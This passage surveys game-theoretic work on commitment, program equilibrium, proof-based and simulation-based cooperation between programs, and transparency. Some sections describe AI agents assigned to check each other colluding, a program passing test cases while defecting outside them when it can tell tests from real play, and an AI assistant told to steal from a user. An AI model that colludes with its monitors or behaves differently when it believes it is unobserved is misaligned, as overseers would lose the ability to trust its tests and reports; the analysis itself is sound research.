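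The traveller's threshold depended on one driver's skill, but this threshold also depends on how many other people are trustworthy. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may hold only for a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers. The calculation treats r as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition rationally, r depends on what they all choose.

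Parfit denied that an act is rational just because it comes from a rational disposition. He imagines that a robber breaks into his house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but what Parfit does under its influence is not, and he calls this "rational irrationality". Gauthier objected that the crazy behavior is useful because it convinces the robber that Parfit is insane. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does. If Parfit then burns his own manuscripts, he achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view the act would still be rational because it comes from a disposition that was good for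 him to have.

In a second case, two people are alone on an island and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, which lets him force the other to work for him. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a careless moment, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. Parfit says it would be irrational for the victim to refuse, although it was rational for him to become someone who would.

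Gauthier at first accepted that the victim should refuse and die, but he later revised his view. Macintosh (2022) gives a principle from the 1994 paper that it is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it. The principle lets the traveller pay, because he ends up with 900 and would have had nothing without the intention to pay. The islander, however, should hand over the coconut, because otherwise he would die as a result of having become a threat-ignorer.

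Parfit replied to an earlier rule of this kind by supposing that ignoring threats had once saved the islander's life. The islander would then have gained from the disposition even counting the explosion, so the rule would again require him to die for a coconut. Gauthier could avoid this by asking only whether the disposition still benefits the agent when he acts. But a traveller who has reached the city gains nothing more from being trustworthy, so on this version he should keep the money, and Gauthier loses his defence of promise-keeping.

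Gauthier had another argument, first made about nuclear deterrence. The philosopher David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the benefit comes from having the disposition, and that the acts it leads to are only unwelcome side effects. This answer works well for the drug, since the robber would leave whether or not manuscripts were burned. It is less convincing for the traveller. The more accurate the driver's predictions are, the less often anyone gets the ride without paying, and with a perfect driver nobody does.

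Parfit's examples do show that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it leads to are foolish. The practical advice stays much the same, because Parfit agrees that the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can. But the difference matters to a traveller who has no drug, contract or strong sense of guilt to rely on, because he may be unable to become someone who pays if he is convinced that paying would be irrational.

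### One-off choices in logical time

A driver who has never met the traveller can base her prediction on how similar people have behaved. In *Logical Time*, the decision theory researcher Abram Demski casts Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, as the driver. Ekman has learned from experience how people with certain expressions tend to behave, and the traveller resembles some of them.

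Demski uses "logical time" informally to mean the order in which facts depend on one another. A chess player may decide not to move her bishop because she played out the move in her head and lost. The real game is logically later than the imagined one because it depends on how the imagined one turned out, even though nobody played the imagined game on a board.

Demski claims that in logical time all games are iterated games. A player forecasts the outcome from similar situations that are simple enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. These simpler cases take the place of earlier rounds, so two players who meet only once could use a strategy designed for repeated play, such as tit-for-tat (cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move). The traveller's one-off choice therefore works like a choice with a record behind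 it, made up of what travellers who reason as he does have done or would do.

A comment on Demski's post gives the example that first suggested the term. Ekman has just caught the traveller lying, and the traveller wants a second chance. Repeating the promise is useless, because he is the same man who just lied. He has to show that he has thought further and understands that a less thoughtful version of himself would cheat, that Ekman would learn from this, and that the next version would die in the desert. He also has to show that he won't reason his way out of the promise during the drive.

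Demski warns readers not to take the idea too seriously, and it does not settle the argument about the cash machine. A causal traveller could agree that drivers learn from cases like his and still refuse to pay, because his refusal can hurt only later travellers. He has a reason to pay only if he also accepts, as functional decision theorists do, that the driver's forecast depends on his choice. The idea does help explain how a stranger could predict him, and why she may already expect an exception that he thinks is unique to him.

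Treating a single meeting as a repeated one also brings in the bad equilibria that the folk theorem allows, and Demski gives the example of two players who nearly always defect. Suppose drivers never stop because they expect every traveller to cheat. Travellers then gain nothing by becoming trustworthy, so they don't, and the drivers' expectation is correct. Better forecasting would not get them out of this. Demski attributes the difficulty to each player learning what the other does while also, by responding to it, teaching the other what to expect. He knows of no good account of how to do both at once.

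The driver in Parfit's story predicts the traveller, but the traveller doesn't need to predict the driver. When two agents try to predict each other, each is trying to be logically later than the other, and Demski notes that this is not always wise. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver settles on going straight before the other has finished thinking, the other must either swerve or crash.

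## Two programs that read each other's code

The driver in the desert could only forecast what the traveller would do, but two programs can read each other's code. Suppose Ann and Ben face a Prisoner's Dilemma and each submits a program to play it. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A program that never finishes counts as defecting. The payoffs are the same as before.

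Game theorists call this a program game. Each player chooses a program to submit, and a Nash equilibrium in these choices is called a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, since neither responds to what it reads. But there are now also equilibria in which both programs cooperate, even though they meet only once.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this idea to Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) presented it again, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium".

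If Ann and Ben both submit this program, the codes match and each gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 0. So neither gains by switching. In the earlier example, Ann needed a deposit with a third party to make her promise credible, and Ben had to move first. Here they both make their promises at once by submitting the program, and each promise depends on the other.

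Under this arrangement, if Ben adds a clause that makes his program defect on some rare occasion, Ann's program will defect every time. A harmless change has the same effect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer skips. If Ben adds one, the codes no longer match and both programs defect. They also defect if Ann writes hers in Python and Ben writes his in C++.

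Ann could give her program a list of other programs to accept, but she would have to work out beforehand which ones to include. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Ann's program compares texts, but she cares only about what Ben's program will do.

### Cooperating on proof

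Ann's program could instead run Ben's program to see what it does. But if Ben's program does the same, hers runs his, which runs hers, and so on without end. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can describe programs once their code is turned into numbers.

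FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it can easily find a proof that the program will cooperate. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because no proof that the program will cooperate exists. Under the same assumption, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other program will cooperate too.

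When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This case is much harder to work out, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 percent guessed that the proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

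Let J be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of J existed, each FairBot would find it, and each would then cooperate because the proof shows that the other does. So if J is provable, J is true, and the axioms are strong enough to prove this implication from the code of the two programs. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever a system of this kind can prove "if J is provable, then J is true", it can also prove J. So a proof of J exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

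The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct. Call it Ψ, and let it state "if Ψ is provable, then J". Suppose that Ψ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof of J, and if J is provable then J is true. So if Ψ is provable, then J. This is what Ψ states, so the argument is a proof of Ψ. Since Ψ is provable, J follows.

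The same reasoning does not make two FairBots defect, because FairBot never acts on a proof of defection. It defects only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also studied the mirror image of FairBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When two copies of this program meet, Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that both will defect, so both do, even though the program sounds more generous than FairBot and never exploits anyone. Critch and colleagues draw the lesson that companies and other institutions about to open their inner workings to each other should first adopt a policy of cooperating once they are sure that the other side will, and drop any policy of cooperating unless they are sure that it won't.

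A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs up to a maximum length, which implies that two FairBots still cooperate if the maximum is large enough. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take impractically long. But the order doesn't affect the result, so a programmer who already knows the proof can have the program check it first, and the search would finish in a fraction of a second.

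The limit on proof length means Ben's program has to be easy to verify as well as cooperative. If he writes tangled code that would cooperate, Ann's FairBot may reach the limit before proving this, and FairBot then defects. Ben's commitment is credible to FairBot only if a short enough proof of it exists.

FairBot is also more tolerant of exceptions than the copy-matching program. Ben can add a comment, or a clause that affects only other opponents, as long as Ann's program can still prove that his will cooperate with hers. But some exceptions may make that hard to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that defects against one named opponent and cooperates with everyone else. It identifies that opponent by searching for a proof, so FairBot would have to prove that this search fails. Whether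 FairBot can do so within its own length limit depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If it can't, it defects, and Ben loses Ann's cooperation because of an exception meant for someone else.

A similar problem arises if Ben's program sometimes defects at random to see what happens. An ordinary FairBot will then defect against it, because no proof exists that Ben's program will always cooperate. Critch and colleagues give a version that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. When two copies of this version meet, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is 90 percent if q is 0.95. So a small rate of random defection need not destroy trust if it is written into the code and the other program allows for it.

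Barasz and colleagues considered it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since defecting would earn 3 instead of 2 at no risk. Their PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot, but it exploits programs that always cooperate.

### Copying a simulated opponent

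Proofs are of little use when the other program is hard to analyse, as a large neural network is. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) returned to the idea of running the other program, in a way that avoids the endless regress. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

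When two such programs meet, Ann's may run Ben's, which may run Ann's again, and so on. At each step there is a chance ε that the program simply cooperates, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, the average is 9 simulations, and about one chain in 200 reaches 50. The program that ends the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it ran, so both programs cooperate every time.

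If Ben submits a program that always defects, Ann's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the defection. Ben gets 3ε on average, which is less than 2 if ε is below two thirds. His program can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat in a repeated game. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds, and 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor δ, so requiring ε to be below two thirds is the same as requiring δ to be above one third in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The players need only one real round, however, because the programs run the simulations before it.

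The table shows what each program does against three opponents.

| Program | Its own copy with an added comment | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching** | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Simulation-based** | cooperates | cooperates | defects with probability 1 − ε |

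Oesterheld proved that the two programs also cooperate if Ann submits a FairBot and Ben submits a simulation-based program. Ben's program either cooperates outright or copies Ann's, so if hers cooperates, his does too. If there is a proof that Ben's program cooperates, Ann's finds it and cooperates, and so Ben's cooperates. This implication is what Löb's theorem needs to guarantee that the proof exists.

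PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the simulation-based program. That program cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε, so PrudentBot can't prove that it would always defect against one. If PrudentBot accepts a proof that the program would defect with probability at least 1 − ε, the two cooperate. The copy-matching program can't cooperate with any of the others, because their code differs from its own.

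### What a population of programs settles on

All these results concern a particular pair of programs, but Ann may not know what Ben will submit. Duclaux and colleagues studied players who choose from a library of eight programs, with the same payoffs as here. The library includes an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, TitForTatBot, a length-limited FairBot that they call DupocBot, and DupocBot's mirror image. They determined the outcome for each pair of programs and had a computer check the proofs.

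Players can also choose between programs at random, which creates infinitely many equilibria. Duclaux and colleagues therefore list the "extreme" ones, which are like the corners of a shape, with the remaining equilibria as mixtures of them. There are 21, in three separate groups:

| Extreme equilibria | Chance that both programs cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
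| 4 | 0 | 0 |

DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player submits it with probability at least 1/9. When everyone submits either DupocBot or the unconditional cooperator, cooperation lasts only if there are enough DupocBots to make defection a bad choice. An unconditional defector earns 0 against DupocBot and 3 against the cooperator, so if cooperators make up more than two thirds of the population, defecting earns more than 2 on average and cooperation breaks down.

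Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations with random proportions of the eight programs, and all ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, and in 955 of them it survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot. Once every program cooperates with every other, all earn 2, so none has an advantage.

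These populations all began with some of each program, which helps cooperation get started. A few DupocBots among unconditional defectors earn 0 like everyone else, except when they meet each other, so they spread very slowly at first. The mix of programs also affects the results. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs that each make an exception against one opponent, in one case DupocBot, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings in the original library depend on the unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption about that problem, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

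Cooperation between programs is not always good for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues consider AI agents assigned to check each other's work, and use joint cooperation to represent collusion.

### Threats as well as promises

Tennenholtz showed that program games have a great many equilibria. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state his result in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A set of payoffs is achievable in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce those payoffs by some choice of actions, with any randomising done independently, and each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest that the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. This is a folk theorem, like the one for infinitely repeated games, but here the game is played only once.

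In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 0, because a player whose opponent defects can always defect too. So the theorem allows very unequal equilibria as well as fair ones. In one, Ann's program always cooperates and Ben's cooperates only 40 percent of the time, which gives Ann 0.2 on average and Ben 2.6. Each program follows this plan if the other's text is exactly as agreed, and defects otherwise. Ann would prefer a fairer arrangement, but she gets at most 0 if she submits any other program.

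The proof of the theorem relies on comparing texts, so these equilibria are as fragile as the copy-matching program. Cooper and colleagues asked whether simulation can achieve the same payoffs. With three or more players, each simulation in Oesterheld's original program may start two new ones, so the number can grow without limit. They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many simulated rounds there will be. Simulation-based programs can then achieve any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff, but without the shared sequence they can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

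Defecting is a cheap punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since it is what a player would want to do anyway. Chicken, the game of two drivers speeding towards each other, shows what happens when carrying out a threat is costly. Suppose the payoffs are:

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If Ann says that she will go straight unless Ben swerves, he has reason to doubt her. Once he is committed to going straight, she would get −10 by carrying out the threat and 1 by swerving. But if her threat is part of a program that Ben can read and she can't change, he knows that the program will carry it out.

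Such a threat can support a fair outcome. Suppose both submit a program that swerves if the other's code is identical and otherwise goes straight. Both swerve and get 2 each. If Ben submits a different program, Ann's goes straight and he gets at most 1. Ann loses nothing by making the threat as long as Ben believes it, because her program never carries it out. But a threat can equally support an outcome that favours one player. If Ann's program always goes straight, Ben's best reply is a program that swerves, and she gets 3 while he gets 1.

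### The race to commit first

Ann therefore gains if she fixes her program first and Ben reads it before fixing his. Ben gains likewise if he goes first. This creates a commitment race, in which each has a reason to commit early, perhaps before finding out what the other has done or thinking through how the other will respond. If both rush to submit a program that always goes straight, they crash and get −10 each. Each program can detect the coming crash from the other's code, but neither has an instruction to swerve.

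A more flexible program doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two AI assistants that have to agree on a meeting time, an example that carries over to Chicken. Suppose Ben's program swerves if Ann's code is "always go straight", and otherwise goes straight. If Ann is confident that Ben has submitted this program, her best choice is "always go straight", which gives her a payoff of 3.

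But she could be wrong, and Ben may have submitted "always go straight" too. If she thinks there is a probability q that he has submitted the flexible program, going straight is worth 3q − 10(1 − q) to her. A program that always swerves would get 1 in either case, so going straight is better if q is above 11/13, or about 85 percent. If Ann and Ben are both that confident that the other will give way, both go straight and crash. Each chose the best program given their beliefs, but those beliefs were false. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a subjective equilibrium.

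### Agreeing on what replaces a crash

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer had earlier proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way both sides play that never leaves either worse off than it would have been otherwise and sometimes leaves at least one better off. For example, two countries about to go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have, without any fighting.

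DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs. Ann first writes the program she would have submitted anyway, which they call her default. She then adds a renegotiation clause, which works as follows:

1. The program checks whether Ben's program also has a renegotiation clause. If it doesn't, Ann's program plays its default.
2. If it does, the program works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
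3. If that outcome is wasteful, each clause names an outcome to replace it that is at least as good for both players.
4. If the two clauses name the same replacement, the programs play it. If they don't, both play their defaults.

Suppose both defaults always go straight and both clauses replace a crash with "both swerve". Ann and Ben then get 2 each instead of −10. Both can keep their aggressive defaults, which still go straight against a program without a clause.

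Players might disagree about the replacement. Ann may want the outcome where she goes straight and Ben swerves, while Ben wants the reverse, and if both insist, they crash after all. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, each player can still be sure of the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other. In Chicken this is 1, the payoff for swerving while the other goes straight. Each player does at least as well by submitting a program that accepts renegotiation to that level, because an efficient outcome might have given them no more than that anyway. So both can count on at least 1 instead of −10, but they can't be sure of getting more.

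The result assumes that each program can read the other's code exactly and recognise a renegotiation clause. A player who expects to do equally well with or without the clause must prefer to include it. Most importantly, players must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. If Ben's program doesn't end up renegotiating with Ann's, it must treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default.

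DiGiovanni and colleagues consider it implausible that Ben's program would punish Ann for adding a renegotiation clause, because the clause doesn't change how her program treats programs that don't renegotiate. But a program that compares texts may punish her by accident. Read literally, the flexible program in the example gives way only to the exact code "always go straight". If Ann adds a renegotiation clause to that code, the text no longer matches, Ben's program goes straight, and she gets −10 instead of 3. The clause is safe only if Ben's program responds to what her program would do, as FairBot does, regardless of how the code is written.

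## A program whose exceptions may go unseen

Ben's program may have access to only part of Ann's code, or only to a noisy signal of what it does. Suppose Ann's program cooperates with his except in one situation, where it defects. Before they play, his program searches hers for exceptions and finds this one with probability q. If it finds the exception, it defects in that situation too. If it finds nothing, it cooperates.

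When the situation comes up, the exception earns Ann T (3 points) if Ben's program missed it and P (0 points) if not, so it earns (1 − q)T + qP on average. Without the exception she would earn R, or 2 points. The exception therefore fails to pay when

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this is one third, so Ben's program can miss almost two in three such exceptions and still deter Ann. The discount factor also had to reach one third in the repeated game, where the punishment was certain but came a round later.

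False alarms weaken the deterrent. If Ben's program also defects with probability e against programs that have no exception, an honest program earns 2 − 3e, and the exception brings no gain only when q − e is at least one third. A search that flags half of all programs, regardless of what they contain, has no deterrent effect because q equals e.

Ben's program could also react more harshly, by defecting in every situation if it finds the clause. If the clause applies in a fraction f of situations and q is the chance of discovery, Ann earns 2 + f − 3q on average, so the clause stops benefiting her once q reaches f/3. For a clause that applies one day in seven, a 5 percent chance of discovery is enough. The same calculation applies to a program that defects at random 3 percent of the time to find out what defecting yields. A 1 percent chance of discovery cancels everything those defections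 earn, because discovery would also end Ben's cooperation on all the other occasions.

### Changes of mind that leak

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, derive the same threshold without programs. Two firms can each cooperate or sue the other. A firm gains a small reward r by suing and loses a much larger amount p if it is sued. Each firm must first discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leak by suing too, it expects to gain r for certain by suing and to lose p with probability ε, so it cooperates when pε is greater than r. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, r is 1 and p is 3, so ε must again exceed one third.

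A person can unintentionally reveal guilt in the same way, as the stranded traveller did by blushing. Halpern and Pass suggest that two countries might both gain by spying on each other.

Halpern and Pass drop the usual assumption that the others' choices stay fixed when one player switches strategy. They let each player hold a belief about how the others would respond to the switch. The player needs only a belief about where the leaks and the reactions to them would settle. Halpern and Pass don't model each leak because a reaction to a leak could itself leak, and so on without end.

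Allowing such beliefs rules out very few strategies. Halpern and Pass assume that all players are rational, that each believes the others would stay rational even if he switched strategies, and so on for higher levels of belief. They prove that these assumptions exclude a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst possible payoff. The test is then repeated on the remaining strategies. Cooperation survives because it can earn 2, while defection can earn as little as 0. Defection also survives, and players' beliefs about leaks need not be accurate. Translucency therefore makes cooperation reasonable for players who expect to be caught if they defect, but it does not show that players will expect this.

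### Exceptions that nobody can detect

Ben's program may find some exceptions reliably and others not at all. Duclaux and colleagues use a transparency map to describe what it can find. For each program Ann could submit, the map specifies the information Ben's program receives about it. This information is a belief, meaning a list of programs with a probability for each. Under full transparency, the belief gives probability 1 to the program Ann submitted. With no transparency, Ben's program receives the same belief whatever she submits.

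An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that does not affect what the other player sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player "has undetectable deviations" if such a change is always available. For any program Ann might submit, any information it might receive about Ben's program, and any action she might want it to take, there must be another program that takes that action and looks exactly the same to Ben's program.

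If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that nobody picks a program or an action at random.) For example, two programs that both cooperate are not in equilibrium, because Ann could replace hers with one that defects and looks the same. Ben's program would receive the same information, so it would still cooperate, and Ann would get 3 instead of 2. The same argument works for any game, so in equilibrium each player's action must be a best reply to the other's, as in a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, programs that play the actions of a Nash equilibrium, whatever they read, are in equilibrium under any transparency map.

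In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in any pure equilibrium even if only Ann has undetectable deviations. By the same argument, her program defects, so Ben's best response is to defect too, even if her program can read his code.

The result holds even if Ben knows something about Ann's program. Learning its length or the language it is written in won't help him if programs of every length and language can both cooperate and defect. He needs information that changes when the program's behavior changes. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing. If Ben can only run Ann's program on a set of test cases, she can make it defect in any case outside the set without changing the results he sees. Tests deter her only if her program can't distinguish them from the real game.

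Ann's program could also be able to deviate undetected in only some situations. If Ben can check what it does every day except Sunday, he has reason to expect defection on Sundays and to defect then himself. They can still cooperate for the rest of the week, provided his program doesn't respond to the Sunday defection by defecting every day.

### How much the programs need to know

When transparency is partial, the outcome depends on how programs act on uncertain information. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with the same library of eight programs as before. Each program now works out what it would do against every candidate on the list it receives. It cooperates if the total probability of the candidates it would cooperate with is at least α, a threshold they call its caution. For example, a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates if it is at least 80 percent sure that it faces a program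 it would cooperate with.

This makes even the proof-based program open to exploitation, because it may now cooperate with a defector that resembles a cooperative program.

Duclaux and colleagues built their lists in two ways. Behavioral maps give more probability to programs that act like the real one, judged by how many opponents in the library the two programs treat differently. Syntactic maps give more probability to programs with similar code, judged by how many edits would turn one into the other. They measured transparency for both on a single scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes.

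For each level of caution, they looked for the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioral maps | Syntactic maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and programs that require certainty need the full code. When caution is 0.7 or less, cooperation requires less transparency with similar code than with similar behavior. The reverse is true when caution is 0.8 or 0.9.

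The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioral maps and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Even at 0.48, the remaining uncertainty about the other program is about the same as if three programs were equally likely.

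Below the thresholds, nearly all populations end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioral maps, where populations cycle among four programs without settling and both sides cooperate in about a fifth of games. The clear thresholds also depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem in logic that affects two pairings in the library. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still wins at high transparency, but for more cautious programs it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between where it is impossible.

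The figures also depend heavily on the caution rule. In both kinds of map, the real program is always the most likely one on the list, so a program that assumed it was facing the most likely candidate would be right at any transparency above 0. The thresholds therefore measure how much information these particular programs need, and a program that made better use of its list could need less.

### Cooperating with similar programs

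In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) consider programs that see, instead of the list, only a single score for how much the two of them differ. A mediator might provide the score, or the programs might be able to tell that they come from the same code base. The simplest such programs cooperate if the score is at or below some threshold and defect otherwise.

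The worked example adds 1 point to each of the standard payoffs, which doesn't change anyone's choice. Each program receives a score equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each program and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Ann and Ben both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so neither score exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

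If Ann lowers her threshold to 0.9 so that her program sometimes defects, the gap becomes 0.1. Her program then cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 percent of the time. Ben's program cooperates if its error is at most 0.9, so it defects 10 percent of the time. Ann gains 1 point whenever her program defects and loses 3 whenever Ben's does, so on average she gains 0.2 and loses 0.3. In effect, Ben's program responds to half of her defections, and responding to one third would have been enough to deter her.

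The programs may cooperate only some of the time. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium if both players choose it, and with a low threshold the programs mostly defect. With thresholds of 0 or less, both always defect, which is also an equilibrium. The distribution of the error matters too. If it follows a bell curve and a cooperator gives the other player 2 points instead of 3, the shared threshold can't be higher than the most likely error, so each program cooperates at most half the time.

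With a suitable score, such programs can achieve any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, much as programs that read the full code can. The proof uses a score that is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, so one bit is enough if it changes whenever a player deviates. A score that never changes leaves only the equilibria of the original game, which agrees with the result on undetectable deviations.

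A score designed this way can support very unequal outcomes, such as those that full access to the code allows. A more natural measure of similarity gives fairer results. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues assume that exact copies get the lowest scores, that the score treats both players alike, and that a high score gives no information about what a program will do. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players then get equal payoffs in any equilibrium, unless another equilibrium is better for both. A player who was getting less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

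This kind of cooperation is harder for programs to learn. In an experiment, pairs of neural networks played a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each and full defection −5. The networks took turns adjusting to do as well as possible against each other. When they started from random settings, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. When each network had first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The practised networks cooperated almost fully at first, but less as they adjusted to each other.

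### Paying to look

An observer may have to give up some payoff to inspect an agent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can do this to simulate the other and learn exactly what the other will do. In the simulation-based programs of Cooper and colleagues, both players can simulate without giving up any payoff.

In the main example, a saver with $100,000 considers letting a company's AI assistant manage it. If the assistant is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and the company split. But the company may have instructed it to steal the whole $150,000. She expects this and keeps her money in the bank, so neither gains anything. The company then shares the assistant's code, and for $7,000 she can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and see whether it would steal.

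If she always checked, the company would never steal and she would do better to save the fee, but if she never checked, it would always steal. In the equilibrium with trust, she checks with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the company without checking, and the company steals with probability 7 percent. The company gets 150 (in thousands of dollars) from undetected theft, 25 from honesty and 0 if she catches it stealing. Its detection threshold is therefore (150 − 25)/(150 − 0), or 5/6, which equals her rate of checking.

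A lower fee makes the company steal less, because even a small risk of theft is then worth checking for. She doesn't check more often, though, because the company's temptation to steal stays the same.

| Fee | Saver checks | Company steals | Saver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5/6 | 1% | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 5/6 | 7% | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 5/6 | 15% | $6,250 |

The company earns $25,000 on average in each case. If the fee is above $20,000, the saver is better off keeping her money in the bank. The equilibrium without trust also remains at every fee in the table, because a saver who is sure the company will steal has no reason to pay for a check.

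Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. Lack of trust is the only obstacle if both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game when the simulated player could commit to an action first.

In other games, the ability to look can hurt the person who has it. In the following game, Ann chooses the row and Ben the column, and her payoff comes first:

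| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ben does better with Left whatever Ann does, so she plays Down and gets 2. If she can see his choice without giving up any payoff, there is a second equilibrium in which he chooses Right, she sees this and plays Up, and she gets only 1. Similarly, Schelling's house seller would have got a better price if he had been unable to learn about the buyer's bet.

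Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners could start a business that would bring each of them 100. The second partner would keep her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, but a wrong guess would send him to prison, so he wouldn't try. If he could simulate her choice of password with little effort, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to go into business with him, and each would miss out on the 100. In games of pure conflict, however, simulation never hurts the player who can use it and never helps the other.

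These results assume that a simulation predicts even the outcome of a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops that assumption, so the observer learns the probabilities but not the outcome. Every equilibrium of the original game then remains an equilibrium, including the bad ones. Simulation still creates better equilibria in some games where players have to agree on one of several joint projects and also trust each other to carry it out.

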